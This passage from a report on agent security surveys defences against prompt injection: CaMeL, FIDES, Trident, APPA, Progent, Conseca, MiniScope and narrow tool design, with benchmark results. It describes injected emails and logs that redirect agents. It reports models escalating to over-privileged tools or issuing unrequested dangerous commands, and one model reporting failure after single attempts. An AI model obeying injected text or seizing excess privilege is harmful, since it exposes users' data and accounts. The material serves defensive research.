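The contents of the event still come from the email. A false lunch time is a nuisance, but a false guest is more serious because many calendar tools email the event details to everyone invited. Willison (2025) illustrates this flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the planner will send the document there even though it never saw the attacker's text.

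The design also works poorly for requests that depend on what the email says. If the user asks the agent to check the last three emails and add a meeting only if somebody has proposed one, the planner can't decide without learning something from them. Willison allows one exception: the controller can show the planner the reader's answer after verifying that it is exactly one of a fixed set of categories. He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats its protection.

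### CaMeL's program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the problem with Bob's address by putting a label on every value. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request, in a restricted form of Python, before anything opens the email. For the calendar request, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email()
event = ask_reader("Find the title, time and guests", email)
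create_event(event.title, event.time, guests=event.guests)
```

Nothing in the email can add a fourth line to the program. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Since `event` comes from `email`, the interpreter marks its title, time and guest list as possibly written by an outsider. The company could let `create_event` accept any title and time but only guests from the user's address book. If the list included anyone else, the interpreter would stop the call or ask the user. The attacker could still choose the title, and could sometimes infer information from which steps the program ran.

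Willison points out a privacy benefit. Extracting a date is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the email, and the company that hosts the planner would never receive it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so it would cost a user nearly three times as much.

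Other models have done much worse with CaMeL. In tests for *Trident*, it completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 82.5% and 86.6%. The same team wrote ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which the content an agent reads nearly always determines part of the plan, and there CaMeL completed fewer than 10%. The policy ended 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1 by denying a call that contained nothing from an attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed. A program written in advance suits a request like "add the meeting in this email" but not one like "do whatever this email needs", where the steps depend on what the email says.

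*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) keeps the isolation but drops the requirement to write everything in advance. Its system, Elba, lets an agent hand the email to a sub-agent and get back a sealed result. The label gets worse only inside the sub-agent. Unlike Willison's reader, the sub-agent keeps its tools, and label checks limit what it can do with them after it has read the email. It could look up the guests in the address book before returning the event.

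With policies on, Elba completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's chat tasks as CaMeL. Ordinary injections failed against both systems even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse attack. Whenever an injection reached a sub-agent, they replaced the sub-agent's whole task with the attacker's text. With policies on, all 735 attacks failed against each of the four models, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks. With policies off, they completed 67% to 76%, but up to 42% of the attacks succeeded.

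### FIDES and the yes-or-no answer

FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner adapt to the email's contents but limits what it sees. It hides data only if showing it would make the session's label more restrictive. The planner might therefore see an email's date but only placeholders for its subject and body. If it needs more, it can open a placeholder, which taints the session, or have an isolated reader answer a question in a fixed format.

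Costa and colleagues work through the conditional version of the calendar request, where the agent should create an event only if one of the last three emails asks for a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the three emails and gets placeholders for the untrusted parts.
2. It asks the reader whether any of them requests a meeting, and requires a yes or a no.
3. It looks at the answer, which is yes.
4. It asks the reader to extract the event details, which stay hidden.
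5. It creates the event using the hidden details.

The answer in step 3 is still untrusted, but FIDES also records its type. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no in a session that performs critical actions while rejecting untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

The tested version did not include these restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks need them. By the paper's count, only 20 of the 97 tasks require the planner to see what a tool returned. The results therefore mainly show what hiding data and using an isolated reader can achieve. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

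| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered more than half of the loss in office tasks, but only about 38% in chat and about a quarter in banking, where many tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. No real attack succeeded with the checks on. With them off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent, so hiding the data stopped many attacks by itself.

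### How much can an attacker do with one answer?

If the planner learns about an email only by receiving one of *k* possible answers, the attacker can do no more than choose among *k* continuations of the plan. That choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes or no carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a day of the year carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5. When the planner asks several questions, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. Suppose it asks four questions about Anna's email:

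| Question | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email propose a meeting? | 2 | 1.0 |
| On which day of the year? | 365 | 8.5 |
| In which half-hour of the day? | 48 | 5.6 |
| With which of 12 colleagues, if any? | 13 | 3.7 |
| All four | 455,520 | 18.8 |

An attacker who controls all four answers can choose among 455,520 outcomes, which is about 19 bits of information. Each outcome is either no meeting or a meeting with a known colleague or no one. None contains a new instruction or a stranger's address. An email address of 20 letters and digits would need about 103 bits.

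Bits measure how many choices the attacker has, not how harmful those choices are. Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest email from the bank and cancel the user's card if the email reports it stolen. The planner needs only a yes or no, which is one bit. An attacker who can forge the email can use that bit to get the card cancelled, while the 18.8 bits in the calendar example could at worst produce a false appointment. *Trident* calls this branch steering. The user's request already contains the harmful action, so the attacker only has to trigger it and doesn't need to pass an instruction through the answer.

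FIDES would allow the cancellation if its policy accepted untrusted yes-or-no answers. SPA, which labels decisions as well as data, would treat the cancellation as influenced by the email and refuse it. It would also refuse the conditional calendar request if creating an event needed a trusted decision. A company that wants to permit one of these actions but not the other has to consider what the worst possible answer would do, which depends on the action. Limiting the number of bits is useful mainly for keeping an attacker from assembling something new out of many small answers.

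### Trident's budgets

Trident, from November 2026, limits those small answers. It uses three models: a planner that never receives untrusted text, a reader that receives it but has no tools, and a third model that writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the company's policy and the list of tools. Because the third model receives no information about what the agent has read or tried to do, an attacker can't manipulate it into writing a more permissive rule.

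A reference monitor keeps two budgets, measured in bits. Each restricted answer reduces the influence budget, β, by the number of bits it could carry, whatever the answer is. The feedback budget, σ, covers the information the planner receives when a query fails or the monitor denies a call, since an attacker may be able to cause either. If the users' decisions and the models' random choices are held fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of actions. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit.

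For the conditional calendar request, the rules might allow one new event. The planner would use one bit to learn whether the email proposes a meeting. The title and time wouldn't use any bits, because they would go straight into the calendar tool without the planner seeing them. If the rules didn't allow an untrusted title, the user would see the exact event and could approve it once. The company's policy can also forbid some calls that even the user can't approve.

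On AgentDojo, Trident completed 68.0% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 79.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far more than CaMeL with the same models. The next table gives results on the harder ReplanInject tasks, with injections present. Each cell lists GPT-4.1 first, then Sonnet 4.5. The attack figures assume the user approves everything.

| System | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% |
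| CaMeL | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% |

The systems that never ask the user stopped nearly every attack but completed almost no tasks. Trident and FIDES with approvals were far more useful, but their security depended partly on the user. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack succeeded against either system. An automated search for better injections, together with attacks designed specifically against Trident, raised the attack success rate with GPT-4.1 to 10.0% for a user who approves everything. The rate remained zero for a careful user.

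The budgets did not affect these results, because the team set them too high to matter. To estimate their effect, the team replayed the recorded runs with a limit of 32 bits on each. With GPT-4.1, the limit lowered task completion from 54.2% to 49.0% and attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Most of the protection came from hiding the text, checking the rules and asking the user. The extra model calls also raised the cost of a GPT-4.1 run to about 10 cents, from just over 1 cent for the undefended agent.

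Trident still had trouble with tasks where the agent had to read an email to learn which actions to take. Across four models, it completed between 22.0% and 41.4% of these 18 tasks. An attacker's request in such a task looks like one more action to take. When the user approved everything, these tasks accounted for 148 of the 175 successful attacks.

### APPA's recovery steps

APPA doesn't need a permanent division between planner and reader. A single agent works normally until a call would break a rule or make the session's label worse. The monitor then lists the permitted options. The agent may need to complete a required step first, such as getting a manager's sign-off. It may be able to run the data through an approved program that removes the risky parts, or ask someone with the right authority to allow this one call. It can also do the reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of the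 conversation.

The calendar request could use a child branch:

1. The agent proposes to read the email, and the monitor warns that this would taint the session.
2. The agent starts a child branch and specifies the form of the answer, such as a yes or no, a date and a start time.
3. The child reads the email. Its own label gets worse, but the main conversation's label does not.
4. The monitor checks that the child's answer has the right form, passes it to the main conversation and discards the rest of the branch.
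5. The agent creates the event.

Step 5 works only if the company has decided to trust answers in this form. The check in step 4 confirms that the answer is a date, but a child compromised by an injection could still return the wrong one. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the answer untrusted unless the company decides otherwise. The permitted forms also exclude free text, so the child couldn't return "Lunch with Anna" as a title. The agent would have to call the event "Meeting", or the company would have to approve another way for the agent to receive the title.

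Discarding a branch removes its text from the conversation but doesn't undo its actions. If the child sent a message before it finished, the message stays sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp and on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks. APPA completed 87% to 91% of Bench-Corp runs and 64.2% to 76.7% of AgentThreatBench runs, depending on the model and the prompt. No attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 runs. Two set-ups based on FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%.

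That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES, because Bench-Corp tests rules that the team's FIDES policies didn't include, such as sending a document exactly once, to the right recipient, after the right approvals. The test with the recovery steps removed is better evidence, because it changes one part of APPA at a time. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Kravchenko and colleagues accept that zero successes in a limited test don't prove that attacks are impossible.

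### Endorsing the email or approving the action

Kellogg asks whether somebody could remove a red label. He thinks most people would accept a text that ten human reviewers had checked, and wonders whether one reviewer would be enough, or even a language model acting as judge. He compares such checks to a website's form validation. The comparison works for a date, since a program can check that the value is a date within the next year. It works less well for a whole email, because no program can check ordinary English for a hidden purpose in the same way.

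How often an agent has to ask the user for permission also depends on what the user reviews. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes endorsing data from approving an action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a critical action, the agent can carry out all ten after asking the user once to endorse the email, but has to ask ten times if the user approves each action instead.

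Endorsement requires nine fewer questions here but makes a mistake more harmful. A user who misses a malicious eighth item approves it along with the rest, whereas a user approving each action separately would see it again as a payment to a stranger. The calendar request needs one question with either method. Approving the event is the better choice because the user only has to check a title, a time and a guest list, and the rest of the email stays untrusted.

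Kolluri and colleagues built the Prudentia system on FIDES. Before opening a hidden email, Prudentia's planner lists the actions it expects to take. It can then ask the user to endorse the email, or open it without endorsement if it expects no critical actions afterwards. The email can't influence this choice because the planner makes it before seeing the text. Prudentia has no equivalent way to clear private data for release, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on who will receive it.

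The team measured how often each kind of agent needs a person. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The approval counts are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every critical action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
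| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

To be safe, an agent without labels has to ask the user about every critical action, because it can't tell which ones an attacker may have influenced. An agent with label checks can ask less often. Labels seemed to make agents less useful in earlier studies, partly because those studies compared a label system that never asks the user with an undefended agent that never has to. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user always approves harmless calls and stops harmful ones.

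### Do people read the requests?

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and there is now good evidence that many do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic also had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

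The testers worked in an artificial environment and may have cared less than they would about their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the setting alone can't easily explain such a low rejection rate, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

The error rate that *Trident* assumes for a careful user looks optimistic given these figures. The paper estimates that at most 0.6% of ReplanInject attacks would succeed if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests showing an attacker's call. Anthropic's testers wrongly approved more than eight in ten. At that rate, attacks would succeed almost as often as they would against a user who approves everything. But Trident asks for approval only about once per run, so its users might pay more attention than someone answering a fiftieth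 request.

If each of Kellogg's ten reviewers independently had a 13.6% chance of spotting the problem, all ten would miss it about 23% of the time (0.864¹⁰). Real reviewers would probably do worse, because an injection that looks like an ordinary office memo to one person will look that way to the others.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are presumably about how to do the work rather than security, but they show that people read the plans.

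### Can a model judge instead?

In the same study, Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did equally well early and late in a session. On this evidence, a single model reviews commands far better than one tired person, and better than ten tired people by the calculation above.

An attacker can also practise against a model. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used ambiguous requests, found a miss rate considerably higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier, partly because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

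Another test gives little evidence of how well the classifier works, because injections rarely succeeded against Claude models even without it. Their success rate averaged only 0.09% without the classifier, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with it.

The classifier has an easier job than a judge that endorses text, because it can compare a proposed action with what the user requested. If an email contains an instruction to send the customer list to some address, that action looks wrong however the instruction is worded. A judge that endorses the email has to predict what a different model will do after reading it. Detectors in the twelve-defence study had the same task, and adaptive attacks beat every one of them most of the time. A model's approval of a whole email is therefore a weak reason to trust the email.

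APPA permits model judges but limits what they can approve. The company states in advance which calls a judge may allow, and each approval covers one exact call and changes no labels. A judge allowed to approve changes to the user's own calendar could approve the entry for Anna's lunch. If an attacker fooled the judge, the user would get a false appointment, but the judge still couldn't approve a payment.

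## How can each tool's own power be reduced?

The colour rule keeps dangerous tools away from untrusted content, but it doesn't make the tools themselves less dangerous. If a label is wrong, or a tired user approves the wrong call, the attacker can do anything the tool can do. Least privilege reduces what each tool can do. For example, an email tool that can only send to five colleagues is of little use to a data thief, even if every other defence fails.

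A developer can apply the principle at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists limits on which tools the agent has, whether the current step may use them, which arguments it may pass, how much of each result the model receives, and how much authority a sub-agent gets. Common software for building agents covers only part of this list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe, and found that they let a developer choose which tools to expose but don't, by default, check the argument values in each call. So even if a shop gives its agent only a refund tool, an injection could still make the agent send a refund to the wrong customer.

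### Three email tools instead of one

Suppose an assistant helps a company's staff answer customers and alerts the support team to urgent problems. It has one email tool, which can read, search, send, delete and change settings throughout the user's account. The developer could replace it with three:

- `read_thread` returns the one conversation that the user has open.
- `draft_reply` saves a reply in that conversation for the user to check and send.
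- `notify_team` sends a short plain-text message to the support team's address.

Now suppose a customer's email contains an injection and the model follows it.

| Injected instruction | One broad tool | Three narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Forward last month's mail to a stranger | Succeeds | Fails, because no tool can read that mail or write to a stranger |
| Delete the inbox | Succeeds | Fails, because no tool deletes |
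| Forward all future mail automatically | Succeeds | Fails, because no tool changes settings |
| Promise the customer a refund | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the user sends the draft |
| Tell the team the problem is solved | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first three attacks become impossible, however well the attacker writes the injection. The false message to the team is still possible because alerting the team is part of the assistant's job, and the tool has no means of checking whether an alert is true.

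Narrow tools also make the colour rule less limiting. `read_thread` is red and `notify_team` is blue, but `draft_reply` needs no colour as long as the user actually reads the drafts. An agent with only `read_thread` and `draft_reply` therefore satisfies Kellogg's rule and can still help with a reply. If the agent had to send the email itself, the session rule would block the reply.

With less powerful tools, the assistant loses functions such as checking whether a customer has written before. The developer could add a read-only search tool, but then an injection could make the assistant copy old mail into a draft, and the user might not notice.

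The tool's code or the service behind it must enforce these limits. An instruction in the tool's description to write only to the team doesn't restrict the tool, because an injection can contradict it.

### Credentials that only read or soon expire

A narrow tool may still use a credential (a key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission) that gives access to a whole account. An attacker who finds a flaw in the tool's code, or gets the agent to read the token from a file, can then use the whole account. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might involve. Noyan argues for supplying only the credentials the current task needs, so that the agent has no others to misuse.

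Often the agent only needs to read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studies agents that read cloud logs to find out why a program failed. An outsider can write to such a log without special access, because a program that fails on an input usually copies it into the error message. Shah hid 32 attacks in realistic logs and reports, gave eight models tools for running commands, and intercepted the commands they issued. Llama 3.3 70B issued the injected command in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Telling the models not to carry out any fixes reduced this rate to zero or close to it for most of them, but Llama still issued the injected command in 30.0% of trials.

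The models sometimes issued dangerous commands that didn't come from the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.4% of trials, and Llama did so in 44% of runs with harmless logs. Shah points out that if the agent could only read logs, no injection could make it run the attacker's code or raise anyone's permissions. The agent could still give the engineer a false diagnosis.

Expiry limits how long an agent keeps authority it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from removing authority once the agent has finished with it. Suppose an agent gets permission on Monday to share a folder. If it still has access on Friday, a hostile web page can exploit that permission. A credential that expired after ten minutes would prevent this, but it wouldn't protect against an injection that arrived within those ten minutes.

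Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. Each credential carries scopes, such as permission to read mail or to make transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes can't fully solve the problem, because a scope covers a kind of operation, while a task involves a particular recipient and amount. A user who wants the agent to pay a plumber £80 has to give it a credential that could also pay a stranger £800, so something other than the scope has to check the recipient and amount.

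### Will the model choose the weaker tool?

A developer might keep the broad tool alongside the narrow ones and rely on the model to use it only when necessary. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task, three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, and any one of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the user wants to record an employee's new manager. The low-privilege tools go through the personnel system, with its usual checks and logs. One high-privilege tool writes directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to change every company directory at once.

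None of the scenarios contains an attack. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a failed connection, but a second call would work. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses a high-privilege tool within five turns and before it has tried every low-privilege tool.

Of eleven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 scored under 10%. Six scored above 30%, and Qwen3-8B was worst at 64.9%. The harmless errors made models much more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one low-privilege tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

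Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, which cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised its over-privileged tool use from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may still use more privilege than it needs for legitimate ones. Telling models to prefer the lowest sufficient privilege worked better, though the effect weakened after failures. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged tool use worked best, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

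The model may not know which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. The original score ignores any use of a high-privilege tool after every low-privilege tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. The paper counted these uses too. The table shows its results for Qwen3.5-397B.

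| What the model received | High-privilege tool too early (original score) | High-privilege tool at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the original score but mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool, as the model tried all three weaker tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Notes and instruction together worked far better, but the model still used a high-privilege tool in nearly two scenarios out of five. The original score can also make a model look much safer than it is. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% with nothing extra, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

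Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each weak tool once and then reported that they had all failed. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better at both.

Models in these tests took more power than they needed even when nobody was attacking them. An attacker who can cause an error, or fake one in the text a tool returns, might be able to make them do it more often. Instructions and training are worth having, but the developer also has to limit the model's privileges from outside the model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a second model can't simply take over as the guard. If it correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%.

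### A policy for each task

Somebody has to set an outside limit, and the right limit changes with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it. A policy fixed in advance can't adapt to such changes. *Sapien* (2026) points out that such a policy must either permit payments, which allows theft while the agent is summarising an inbox, or forbid them, which stops the agent from issuing refunds.

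Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google system in which a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer trusts, such as a list of the company's email addresses. Like Trident's rule-writing model, it is never given the emails the agent reads, so an injection in one of them can't change the policy.

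For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca's model wrote rules that let the agent send email only from the user's account, only to work.com addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and that forbid it from deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason in ordinary language, so a person can check whether the rule matches its reason.

Conseca writes its rules as text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. A pattern that matches "@work.com" anywhere in an address would also accept eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language, with conditions such as a required ending for an address.

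In a test of 20 office tasks, each run five times, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with an early version of Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that blocked every change and 12.2 under one that blocked only deletion. But the policy against deletion let the agent obey a planted email asking it to forward all messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

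That exception is the design's weakest point. When the steps depend on what an email says, Conseca's model has the same problem as CaMeL's planner, because it must choose which actions to allow without reading the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and also that the policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants. It also matters which information the developer chooses to trust. Their prototype trusts file names, but a downloaded attachment may keep the name its sender chose.

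### How Progent changes a policy during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. Each of Progent's rules names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, a policy might look like this:

```
allow search_emails  when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
allow read_emails    when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"
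```

The conditions can also compare numbers, match text patterns or require a value to be on a list. Progent checks every call before it runs. It applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the tool's result, so an injection can't trigger an update by itself. If the policy may need an update, a model reads the result and proposes a new one.

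An injection can influence that proposal, so Progent checks whether the new policy would allow anything that the old one didn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, while an expansion needs approval. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one is still an expansion.

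There are too many possible calls to compare one by one, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the old policy allows payments up to £100 and the new one allows payments up to £50, no such call exists. If the old policy allows £100 to the landlord only and the new one allows £50 to anyone, the solver finds a £50 payment to someone other than the landlord.

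In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. Its tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's to-do list | Allow reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion |
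| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing |
| Recent emails, one with an injection to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending email, if the injection fools the model | Expansion |

The solver correctly identifies both expansions, but it doesn't distinguish the first, legitimate one from the last, which is an attack. Both come from text in an email. Progent guarantees that the agent never gains a permission without approval, so its security depends on the person or setting that approves.

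### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent in a bad case, in which the user approves every expansion. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Charts in the paper show that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

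Most of the protection came from the first policy. When the team kept it unchanged throughout the task, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 2.5%. When they allowed updates and approved every expansion, it fell to 1.0%, and automatically refusing every expansion brought it slightly lower. Only 6% of updates were expansions. That figure would probably be higher in an office where people often ask an agent to act on what it reads, because few AgentDojo tasks require this.

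No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the team assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. Most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so ordinary users would probably do worse than the assumed reviewer.

The AgentDojo results also depended on the team's handwritten rule allowing harmless read-only tools in every task. A developer who copies this rule should leave out web fetch, because it can also send data out. The Agent Security Bench tests used no handwritten rules, and most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions looked relevant to the user's task. With rules written by people who knew which tools to trust, none of these attacks got through.

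Progent also helps with better models. It reduced the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%. Success rose only slightly when Progent's developers tried injections designed to manipulate the policy updates, though an independent adaptive test is stronger evidence than the developers' own.

Some attacks need no extra permission. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a different hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop an attacker who stays within what the task requires. It also can't stop an attacker from changing the contents of a permitted call, such as the summary the agent posts to Slack.

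Each Progent rule covers a single call, so it can't prevent the flood of emails to the CEO that worried Kellogg. *Sapien* extends Conseca's approach to rules that take earlier steps into account, and such rules could limit the number of emails. Rules for one agent may also miss a danger that involves several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes an agent that can't read sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's access to it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses part of this problem for coding agents. Its system, CapScope, caps authority before any agent reads the project's files, and sub-agents can receive only a share of that authority.

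### MiniScope asks the user for the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its policy on the documentation of services like Gmail, which lists the operations that each OAuth scope permits. No language model writes the policy. If scope A permits everything that scope B does and more, MiniScope ranks A as the broader permission.

The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that are new. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the approved scopes and adds the real credential before the call reaches the service.

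Finding the smallest set takes some calculation because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost equal to the number of operations it permits, and minimises

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ,

where *x*ₛ is 1 if it chooses the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and the chosen scopes must cover every call in the plan. Suppose the agent needs to list events and read settings. One scope permits listing events and one other operation, a second permits reading settings and one other operation, and a third permits both plus one more. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would give the first two, at a total cost of 4. The third scope alone costs 3.

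Counting operations gives deleting a calendar the same weight as reading its name, though a developer can assign different weights. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that in Google's and Microsoft's published tables, a task can have two sufficient sets, neither of which contains the other. Someone then has to decide which set would be worse for an attacker to have.

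Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets read-only access to Gmail and finds an instruction in the email to delete the message after replying. Its new plan includes sending and deleting, so MiniScope asks the user for full access and the user refuses. A less careful user, who expected a request for permission to send, might approve. If the user had already granted full access earlier in the session, MiniScope wouldn't ask. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within granted permissions. They also assume that users make sound decisions and that each service's tools do what the documentation says.

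The MiniScope evaluation used generated requests for ten real applications to measure how well the system limited permissions and how much it got in the way, but it did not measure attack success. Commercial language models that had to choose the scopes themselves found the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope's calculation added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. That is better than confirming every operation, but still a lot for people who tend to approve requests without reading them.

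The same calculation can find excessive permissions before an agent is in use. Zhu and colleagues applied it to connectors, the ready-made links between AI assistants and services such as Gmail, and found six real connectors with more permissions than their tools needed. A company can remove such unneeded permissions without asking its users anything.

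## What have companies built into their products?

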